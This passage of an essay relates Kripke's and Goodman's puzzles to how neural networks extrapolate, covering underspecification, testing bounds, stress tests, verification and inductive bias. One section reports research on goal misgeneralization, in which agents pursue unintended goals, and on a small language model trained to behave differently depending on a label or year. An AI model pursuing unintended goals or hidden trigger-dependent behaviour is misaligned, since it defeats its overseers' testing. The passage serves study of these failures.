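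The first small network computes addition on all 65,536 pairs. On the same pairs, it also computes the function that adds inputs up to 255 and returns 5 for any larger input. No run can distinguish these two descriptions, because the network can't accept the number 256. If engineers enlarge it to take bigger numbers, they have to supply new weights, so the old weights alone don't determine its output for 256.

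The two descriptions are equally good for an owner who will only use numbers up to 255, but the choice between them matters to someone who hears that the network "adds" and expects an enlarged version to keep adding.

### Errors and the ideal rule

Kripke's second objection is that dispositions can't determine meaning, because people make systematic mistakes. Suppose someone answers "10" to "6 + 5", "11" to "6 + 6" and "12" to "6 + 7". We would like to say that she means addition and makes a systematic error. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function.

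Suppose that a network returns the sum for 65,000 of the 65,536 pairs and something else for the other 536. We could say that it adds and makes 536 mistakes, or that it computes, without any mistakes, a function that differs from addition on 536 pairs. The second description fits the outputs exactly. The first depends on a rule that the outputs are supposed to follow, and whoever gives the description has already chosen that rule. Kripke made the same point about calculating machines. A machine can break down, but nobody can count an output as a breakdown without assuming which function the machine was supposed to compute. For a calculator, the designer's plans settle this. The engineers' intentions can also supply a standard for a trained network, but these are facts about the engineers, and they enter training only through the examples and the loss.

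Barman and colleagues gave language models a written rule for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right, carrying where necessary, and asked them to apply it and write down every intermediate state before giving the sum. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 pairs of 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states. The strongest systems of 2026 might do better, but the result shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that a model carried out the stated procedure. Even a correct sequence would not have settled which rule the model followed, because the intermediate states are also outputs.

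Barman and colleagues expect a system that has the rule to extend it to longer numbers, or at least to get worse gradually because of limits on memory or precision. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the models have learned regularities confined to the training distribution. This is a reasonable way to predict how a model will handle longer numbers. As a test for having the rule, however, it depends on an idealisation, because someone has to decide how much failure to excuse as a limit on memory. Most people would fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, for example, but we excuse this and still take them to mean addition.

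A system can also fit a rule by coincidence. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a person silent in a cemetery, who may be observing a custom of reverence or may have a sore throat and never have heard of the custom. Kripke's answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that no inner fact makes the difference. A community counts someone as meaning plus if her answers agree with its own in enough cases, and it corrects her when they do not. Barman and colleagues object that a model under test has no such continuing relationship with a community, since it is only tested against a benchmark, a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases.

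The rule a network follows may matter less to its owner than this dispute suggests. The owner mostly wants the rule as a short way to predict the network's outputs on inputs nobody has run, and any description that predicts them equally well would do. Whether those outputs are mistakes depends on what the network is for, and its users can state that purpose without settling which rule it follows.

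### The same doubt about Goodman's record

Kripke's doubt about "plus" also applies to entrenchment, since past uses of "green" fit grue as well. Dorst considers whether Goodman could reply that each speaker should count only her own projections, since she knows which class she had in mind. Dorst argues that Goodman cannot say this, because he held that only use distinguishes "green" from "grue". If so, nothing makes it true that she was using one and not the other. Her problem is then Kripke's problem with a colour word in place of "plus", and Goodman's riddle is a special case of it. Any solution to Kripke's problem would also separate green from grue.

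The argument depends on Goodman's premise. Dorst suggests that two predicates might differ even if nobody could put the difference into words, which would give speakers a basis for telling them apart, but adds that Goodman would have rejected the idea.

Kowalenko, in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, connects Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles in another way. He changes quus so that it adds numbers below 57 and subtracts larger ones, and pairs it with "quinus", which does the reverse. People who learned arithmetic with these two would have to mention 57 to define "plus", so "plus" and "quus" are symmetrical in the same way as "green" and "grue". Kowalenko argues that both puzzles arise because someone can change what all the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true, a result he takes from Hilary Putnam. He concludes that the puzzles need a single solution.

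A log of a network's past runs is open to the same doubt. Even if it contains a million correct sums, anyone who treats it as a record of *adding* is projecting beyond the entries. The network has one advantage over Dorst's speaker, because its weights determine what it would return for any other pair it can accept. The log therefore comes from a definite function, even if nobody knows which.

### What counts as the input

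Two networks f and g agree on a set S if f(x) = g(x) for every x in S. A claim that they agree is incomplete unless it specifies S. The small networks agree on pairs of numbers below 57 and on no others.

Similar scores do not show that two networks agree, even on S. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B the same 214 school arithmetic problems in words. The larger model solved 91.6 per cent and the smaller 90.2 per cent, which is 18 failures against 21. Depending on how far those failures overlapped, the number of problems that only one model solved could be as low as 3 or as high as 39. The gap was wider on a second test, in which each model had to write a formula for one problem and then use that formula on another problem with the same structure and new quantities. The larger succeeded on 86.9 per cent and the smaller on 72.0 per cent.

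For an image classifier, S could contain either photographs as the camera stored them or the arrays of 150,528 numbers that a program produces by shrinking them. Two classifiers that agree on every array can still disagree about a photograph if their programs shrink it differently.

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, its *context*, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one token, usually with the help of random numbers, and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. The input can therefore mean several things:

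- If the function runs from a context to the probabilities, the context is the whole input. Frozen weights fix the output, apart from small rounding differences between machines.
- If the function runs from a context to a finished text, the input also includes the sampler's settings and its random numbers.
- If users care about what could happen, the output for a context is a range of texts with a probability for each, and a single run shows only one of them.

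Whether two models agree depends on whether the question is about their most probable answers or the probabilities they assign to them. Suppose both give "125" as the most probable continuation of "68 + 57 =", one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.60. They give the same answer if the sampler always takes the most probable token. If it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the second model gives some other answer about four times in ten.

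Small differences also accumulate over a long text. If two models that sample with the same random numbers pick the same token with probability 0.999 at each step, the chance that they still match after 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After the first mismatch, they respond to different inputs.

A model's input is its whole context, which includes the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents, as well as the user's question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ contexts that are exactly 100,000 tokens long, about 10⁴⁶⁹˒⁸⁹⁷, which is far more than the number of possible pictures in the classifier example. A tester who asks two models a million separate questions tests them only on very short contexts. The models may agree on all of them and still answer one of the same questions differently at the end of a long conversation.

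## Finding the inputs on which agreeing networks differ

If two networks have agreed on every input so far, testing them on more inputs may reveal a difference. Whether this works depends on which inputs they differ on. Random testing quickly finds a difference between some pairs of networks but can never find one between others.

### What random sampling rules out

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 50,000 training photographs of cats and dogs and guesses on all others. It does as well on the training set as a network that recognises the animals. Ten new photographs from the same source will almost certainly distinguish the two, because the memorising network has one chance in 1,024 of guessing all ten correctly. The flipped rule from the cat-and-dog example would get any number of such photographs right, because it errs only when the top-left pixel is yellow, which never happens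 in photographs from this source.

The memorising network's answers depend on whether an input was in the sample, much as grue depends on whether someone examined the stone. Neth's *Random Emeralds* gives an argument against grue that applies to such cases. The argument is Bayesian, so the support for a hypothesis depends on its prior (its probability before the evidence came in) and on how probable it makes the evidence. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make the observations equally probable, so any difference in support must come from their priors. Neth derives a difference in priors from two assumptions. The first is random sampling, which means that every order in which someone might examine the emeralds is equally probable. The second is that colour is independent of this order, so learning which emeralds are green gives no information about when they will be examined.

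It follows that all sequences with the same number of green and blue stones are equally probable. Suppose someone will examine n emeralds, and the boundary in the definition of grue falls after the first k. "All emeralds are grue" then requires one particular sequence, k green stones followed by n − k blue ones. The number of sequences with k green stones is

C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!),

so the grue hypothesis can have a prior of at most 1/C(n, k). With k = 5, the limit is 1/252 for ten emeralds and 1/15,504 for twenty. No such limit applies to "all emeralds are green", because only one sequence has n green stones.

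Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could instead assume that all sequences with the same number of grue and bleen stones are equally probable, and derive a limit on green. Neth replies that this assumption does not follow from random sampling. With two stones and the boundary between them, "grue, then bleen" means two green stones and "bleen, then grue" means two blue ones. The assumption therefore makes these two outcomes equally probable, which random sampling gives no reason to believe. If two blue stones have probability 0.6 and two green ones 0.4, a stone that is grue has probability 0.6 of being the second one examined. Grue thus carries information about the order in a way that green does not, whichever word people learned first. A defender of grue can deny that colour is independent of the order, but that claim about emeralds does not follow from a choice of vocabulary. Neth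 leaves open what justifies our belief in this independence.

The same reasoning explains why a network is unlikely to be right only on the photographs that a tester has drawn at random. The weights are already fixed, so whether the network gets a photograph right does not depend on when the tester draws it. The training photographs do not meet this condition, because training adjusted the weights to get them right, so a test needs photographs from outside the training set.

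Neth's argument does not apply to the flipped rule. The source never yields a photograph with a yellow pixel, so a sample from it is not a random sample of all the photographs the network will receive. Neth sets aside such cases, including a shady broker who chooses which emeralds to show and a mine where the green stones lie nearer the surface.

### What a clean test run bounds

Let p be the proportion of inputs from a source on which two networks disagree. The chance that n independent random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

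p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A tester who finds no disagreement in n tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests this is 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 out of 100 such test runs would have produced a disagreement. The bound does not depend on the size of the networks or the number of possible inputs, so it can be used even when there are too many inputs to test them all. It is not very tight, however, because a service that handles a million inputs a day could still receive about 300 on which the networks disagree. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests with no disagreement. The test inputs must also be independent, so the bound does not apply to 10,000 frames from a video of one cat.

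The bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem about how far a low error rate carries over to another source, and the same inequality applies to disagreement. It uses a *weight ratio*, which is the smallest value of a group's share of the old source divided by its share of the new one, among all groups of inputs that make up at least some chosen share of the new source.

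Suppose one camera model took 1 per cent of the old photographs and takes 10 per cent of the new ones, and nothing else has changed. The ratio is 0.1, so a disagreement rate below 0.03 per cent in the old source guarantees a rate below 0.3 per cent in the new one. If that camera took none of the old photographs, the ratio is 0 and there is no guarantee, so the networks may disagree on every picture it takes.

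### Rivals from ordinary training

Rival projections can also arise without anyone setting out to construct them, as in an example that involves no neural network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated infections from the early stages of an epidemic. The model's two unknowns are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average time they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. If time is in days, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day. But infections peak at about 0.4 per cent of the population with the first pair and about 30 per cent with the second. D'Amour and colleagues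 found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Models can also fail on new inputs for other reasons. Some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink with which surgeons mark suspicious spots, because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training pictures. Retraining would tend to reproduce this fault, whereas underspecification shows up as differences between models with equal scores.

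D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training image classifiers repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They trained 50 versions of a common network, ResNet-50, and 30 of a larger one, BiT, which had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. They tested all of them on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, on corrupted copies of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, and how often two runs gave the same image different labels.

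| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy, heavily pixelated copies | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy, copies with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement, ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement, ImageNet, only the object types in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
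| Disagreement, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten versions of a medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed more from one another on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The probabilities that two of these versions gave were similarly reliable for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

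McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found larger differences in a language task. They took BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentence pairs from the training distribution, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

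McCoy and colleagues then used sentences on which shallow rules of thumb fail. One such rule, that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across runs. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the runs used features of syntax, while the others relied on something like a list of the words.

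These 100 networks were not strict rivals, because two of them gave the same label to only 93.1 per cent of the ordinary pairs on average. Their nearly equal scores did not show these disagreements, but anyone could have found them by comparing the networks' answers one by one, without knowing the correct labels.

Differences between scores can also arise by chance when the test set is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs each for a smaller and a larger version of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation would remain with an unlimited test set.

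### Repeated runs of newer language models

The BERT experiment varied only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, in which a model learns a particular task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied pretraining, the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models' final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another.

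Each model then learned to give the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on unmixed examples reliably predicted accuracy on mixed ones. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on mixed examples, about as many as a random choice would give.

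Making two models agree more closely did not make them extrapolate alike. Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on pretraining text. The students' most probable next token then matched the teacher's in 83 to 84% of cases, up from 81%, but their accuracy on mixed examples stayed at about 7%.

Yang and Park found a similar spread in the two sizes they tested of Pythia, a family of public language models. Each size has ten public pretraining runs that differ only in the random seed. After fine-tuning, the models had to combine two separately learned facts about invented people, cities and countries. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. Yang and Park do not know whether this holds for much larger models, which are expensive to pretrain repeatedly.

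Other studies of language models found more agreement. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared models trained from three random seeds by checking whether each gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it was above 0.160 in a tenth of cases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between training runs. Late in training, these probabilities converged again for larger models but not for smaller ones. Runs agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. A tester with little time should therefore look for inputs that separate the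 networks among rare words and unusual combinations.

### Agents that pursue another goal

Engineers often use *reinforcement learning* to train networks that choose actions, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Two agents trained this way may earn the same reward throughout training and then behave quite differently in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term for cases in which the reward was correct and the agent keeps its skills in the new situation, but its behaviour there fits a goal that nobody intended. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not represent a goal internally.

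In their main example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. In those episodes, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same actions. In the test, the agent was given a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was also a failure to generalise, but a failure of skill, because the agent's behaviour no longer fitted any goal.

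An agent's own success can also put it in an unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which it earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When tested on episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters, a fault that short test episodes would not have revealed. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this fault.

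To show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, a tester must rule out incompetence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, which nearly always collected the coin during training. If the agent scored low when the coin was elsewhere, that could also mean it could no longer play. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents do at the suspected wrong goal. In a game where keys open chests, no test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent that carried more than three keys was overvaluing keys.

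Many of these examples were constructed deliberately, as Shah and colleagues point out, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a more systematic study of agents from over 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose behaviour comes close to grue. They trained a small model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0, because the rewards had selected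 Alice's behaviour. In another version the labels were years. Training on 2025 tasks improved the results for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. The researchers installed these behaviours themselves, so the experiment shows only that they are possible.

### Stress tests

A *stress test* runs a network on inputs chosen to reveal a particular dependence. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three forms. A stratified test compares performance between groups within the ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing in an input that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. For example, a contrastive test that recolours the top-left pixel of a cat photograph would expose the flipped rule.

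A stress test covers only features that somebody thought of. Shah and colleagues list some features that stay fixed throughout most training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. If networks that passed all the existing tests differ widely on the next one, there are probably more such features to find.

Small groups can also make noise look like a real difference. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions, and the versions' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels at random. For one type, with 437 pictures, 29 per cent of shuffles produced as much variation as the real labels. For another, with 798 pictures, only 3 per cent did, which suggests a real difference, though D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

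Agreement between repeated runs can mislead too, because all the runs may share a bias and settle on the same rival. D'Amour and colleagues regard the spread between runs as a conservative indication of what the data leave open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a similar effect when language models write programs from incomplete descriptions. In one collection of such tasks, all ten of a model's programs behaved alike on between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, even though the descriptions allowed several readings.

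A network's result on a stress test does not carry over to another run of the same training. D'Amour and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simplified kind of network, that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error while hardly affecting others with the same score on ordinary test data. Engineers who retrain a network therefore have to repeat its stress tests.

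### Training networks to disagree

Engineers can deliberately train a rival network rather than rely on a random seed to produce one. Two methods from 2022, D-BAT and DivDis, do this using unlabelled inputs from the new source.

D-BAT first trains a network in the ordinary way, then trains another on the same labelled examples with an extra penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

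−log[p₁(cat)·p₂(dog) + p₁(dog)·p₂(cat)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. The expression in brackets is the chance that they would give different answers if each answer were a random draw from these probabilities. If the original network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the new one does too, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. If the new network gives "dog" only 0.1, the penalty falls to −log 0.82, or about 0.2. When the labelled photographs all have a red pixel and the unlabelled ones a yellow pixel, the flipped rule fits the labels perfectly and avoids most of the penalty, so this training pushes the new network towards it.

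DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, which all fit the labelled examples. On the unlabelled inputs it penalises the *mutual information* between the answers of two heads,

I = Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where the sum runs over every pair of answers a and b. This quantity is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A further term keeps each head's proportions of cats and dogs close to those in the training data, because a head that called every unlabelled picture a dog would also have zero mutual information with the rest. Afterwards a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the engineers keep the head that gets them right. A label for one cat with a yellow pixel is enough to reject the flipped rule.

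Both methods depend on the unlabelled inputs. If these all have red pixels too, neither method can find the flipped rule. If half are red and half yellow, DivDis favours the flipped rule, because it agrees with the plain rule exactly half the time and their mutual information is zero. D-BAT has trouble with this mixture, because its penalty also pushes the new network to mislabel red-pixel photographs, which lowers the network's accuracy on new labelled photographs from the original source. If all the unlabelled inputs are yellow, the two rules always give opposite answers and their mutual information is at its maximum, so DivDis penalises the flipped rule while D-BAT favours it.

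A large network can also memorise the unlabelled inputs and give the opposite answer on each without following any general rule. To detect this, engineers can hold out some of the unlabelled inputs and check whether the disagreement extends to them. Even if it does, this shows only that the rival network is consistent with the labelled data, and ordinary training might still almost never produce it.

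Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several rival functions that fit the data and referring an input to a person whenever the functions disagree. If the system acts only when all of them agree, it may refer too many cases. If it weights them by probability, the result depends on the chosen prior, which raises again the question of which rivals to take seriously.

### Proving that two networks agree

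A search that finds no input on which two networks differ doesn't prove that none exists. For the two small adding networks, checking all 65,536 pairs would show whether one exists. For larger networks, a proof has to cover whole regions of inputs at once. Many networks use units that are either on, passing their value along unchanged, or off, replacing a negative value with zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear function. A solver can therefore divide a region into cases according to which units are on, and find the largest difference between the two networks in each case.

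Take two networks with a single input x,

f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1, the unit that computes max(0, x − 1) is off, so the difference between f and g is zero. This proves that the networks agree on infinitely many inputs. If the region extends to x = 2, the unit is on for x between 1 and 2, and the difference there is 2(x − 1). The difference is largest at x = 2, where f gives 2 and g gives 0, so the solver returns x = 2 as a separating input.

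This can take a lot of computation because N units can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of on and off. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks used in a standard set of test problems have only five inputs and 300 units each, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete even for a single network, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, solvers calculate bounds on each unit's value and skip any combination that these bounds exclude. In a small region most units cannot switch, so few cases remain.

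Bounding each network's output separately can also overstate how much the two differ. In the example, f and g both lie between 0 and 1 when x does, so separate bounds would allow a difference of up to 1. Tools such as ReluDiff, from 2020, track the difference between corresponding units through both networks. This works well if one network is a copy of the other with its weights rounded to fewer digits. It is much harder for two networks trained from different starting weights, because their units do not correspond. Published proofs of agreement have mostly involved networks with hundreds or thousands of units. Tools that check one network at a time can handle some much larger image classifiers, but only for very small changes to a given picture. They are still far from able to handle large language models.

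Even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone could run. If a picture has 784 pixels and each can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, possible versions. They all look alike, and none has a conspicuous mark in the corner. A proof about such a region can't show whether a network follows the flipped rule unless the region includes yellow pixels.

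Two networks can give different labels even if a proof shows that their scores never differ by more than 0.01. If the sign of the score decides between cat and dog, one network could output 0.005 and the other −0.005. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a proof that holds only narrowly may fail for the network in use. A separating input from a solver is easy to check by running both networks on it. If they agree there, the solver's model of the networks is wrong or too coarse. A claim that the networks agree throughout a region is harder to check this way, but a single disagreement inside the region refutes it.

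## Predicting the extrapolation from how the network was trained

A separating input shows how two trained networks differ. An engineer may want to predict, before spending time and money on training, which of several rival projections a procedure will produce. The prediction has to be based on something other than the training data, such as the network's architecture (the operations its layers perform and how they connect), the loss, or the way the inputs are encoded.

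### No free lunch

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These three features allow 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl, and there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that label each kind tasty or not tasty. If the person has tried six kinds and disliked them all, only 2² = 4 of these functions fit, and they differ only in how they label the two untried kinds.

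In this example, a learning algorithm is any rule that turns the six results into predictions for all eight kinds. The table compares an algorithm that predicts "not tasty" for both untried kinds with one that predicts "not tasty" for the seventh and "tasty" for the eighth.

| True answer, seventh kind | True answer, eighth kind | Accuracy of "not tasty, not tasty" | Accuracy of "not tasty, tasty" |
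|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 100% | 50% |
| not tasty | tasty | 50% | 100% |
| tasty | not tasty | 50% | 0% |
| tasty | tasty | 0% | 50% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

The other two possible predictions also average 50 per cent. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. If all possible functions are equally probable, every algorithm that chooses between two labels is right half the time, on average, on inputs outside its training data. Wolpert concluded that even cross-validation, which keeps whichever of several algorithms makes the fewest errors on data held back from training, has no better formal justification than keeping the one that makes the most.

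An algorithm can do better than 50 per cent only if the four functions are not equally probable and it favours the right ones. Suppose that the first function in the table has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Predicting "not tasty" twice then has an expected accuracy of 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 80 per cent, and predicting "tasty" twice has 20 per cent. An algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some functions over others. Every algorithm has one, since it has to return one of the four functions. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) makes the related point that induction always needs some prior assumption about the subject, so scientists cannot use machine learning to draw conclusions from data alone, as some hope to.

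### Networks that continue in a straight line

Researchers have worked out what some of these biases are for neural networks. The best understood concerns networks built from ReLU units, the kind that replace negative values with zero. With one layer of such units, the output for an input x is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ are weights. Start at the origin and move in a fixed direction v, so that x = tv, with t the distance travelled. Unit j then computes max(0, t(wⱼ·v) + bⱼ). Once t is large, the sign of wⱼ·v decides whether the unit is on, and it never switches again. From there on, every further step of length one adds the same amount to the output,

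β = Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·v), summed over the units that are on,

so the network continues in a straight line whatever the curve it learned from the data.

This argument does not show how far away the straight line begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that it begins soon for an idealised network with two layers, unlimited width and extremely small training steps. The slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

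A network might learn y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1. If it continues in a straight line from each end of that range, keeping the curve's slope there, it will return 5 for x = 3 instead of 9. Its function is then x² inside the training range and 2|x| − 1 outside, which looks a lot like grue, with the edge of the data in place of t. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Networks with tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, extrapolated the tanh function well and other functions badly.

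ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data cover enough directions. A network trained on y = 2x only for positive x might compute 2·max(0, x), which is right for positive inputs but returns 0 for negative ones. Xu and colleagues proved that the idealised network converges to the correct linear function if its training inputs extend in all directions from the origin. In experiments, the errors were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training, as the top-left pixel does in the cat-and-dog example. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason a network may misclassify a camel outside the desert if every camel in its training data was in a desert.

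Engineers can also build the right curve into the network. The shortest route to a place u in a road network satisfies

dₖ(u) = minᵥ [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)],

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance using at most k roads and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A network that takes minima by design has only a sum left to learn, and a sum is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated to unfamiliar graphs, while networks that added up their neighbours' values did well within the training range and badly outside it.

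In another experiment they changed only the inputs to a network that had to predict how bodies move under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. When the researchers also supplied the quantity m(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖³ for each pair of bodies, where x and x′ are their positions and m is the mass of the second, the network extrapolated better to new masses and distances. This quantity can be calculated from the other inputs, so it added no information, but it expressed the problem in the terms of Newton's law, which they already believed.

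### Networks that fall back on a constant

A different pattern appears with photographs and text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards one constant answer. This is the best answer for a network that has to ignore its input,

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ).

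For a classifier trained in the usual way to give probabilities, f* is the proportion of each class in the training data. For a network trained on squared error, f* is the average of the training answers.

Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, three losses and several architectures. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions were to f*. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds fixed numbers, called bias terms. Training shapes the weights to respond to the combinations of features that occur in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs mostly have other combinations, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the bias terms determine the output. In the networks they examined, the bias terms alone gave an answer close to f*.

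The loss therefore affects what a network does with strange inputs, even when it makes little difference on familiar ones. In one experiment, networks sorting pictures into ten classes earned 1 point for naming the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one, and got 0 for declining to answer. Some networks learned to predict the points for each choice. Naming any class earns (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 points on average, which is worse than 0, so a network that falls back on the averages declines. Others learned in the standard way to name the class, so they never fall back on declining. Both kinds scored similarly on the training distribution, but as the pictures got noisier, the first kind declined more often while the second kept guessing.

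The rule has exceptions. Digit images that the researchers had altered to fool the network produced a stronger signal, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs also moved away from the constant when the researchers added speckled noise. It gave higher ages to noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

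The drift and the straight lines concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues let the numbers in the input grow without limit. If a classifier's score s grows in a straight line, the probability it gives for one class, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), approaches certainty, so its answer becomes more confident with distance. The drift makes the answer less confident, but it appears in inputs such as blurred or sketched photographs, whose pixel values stay in the ordinary range. To use either rule, one has to know how the new inputs will be unusual.

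### The lowest-degree solution

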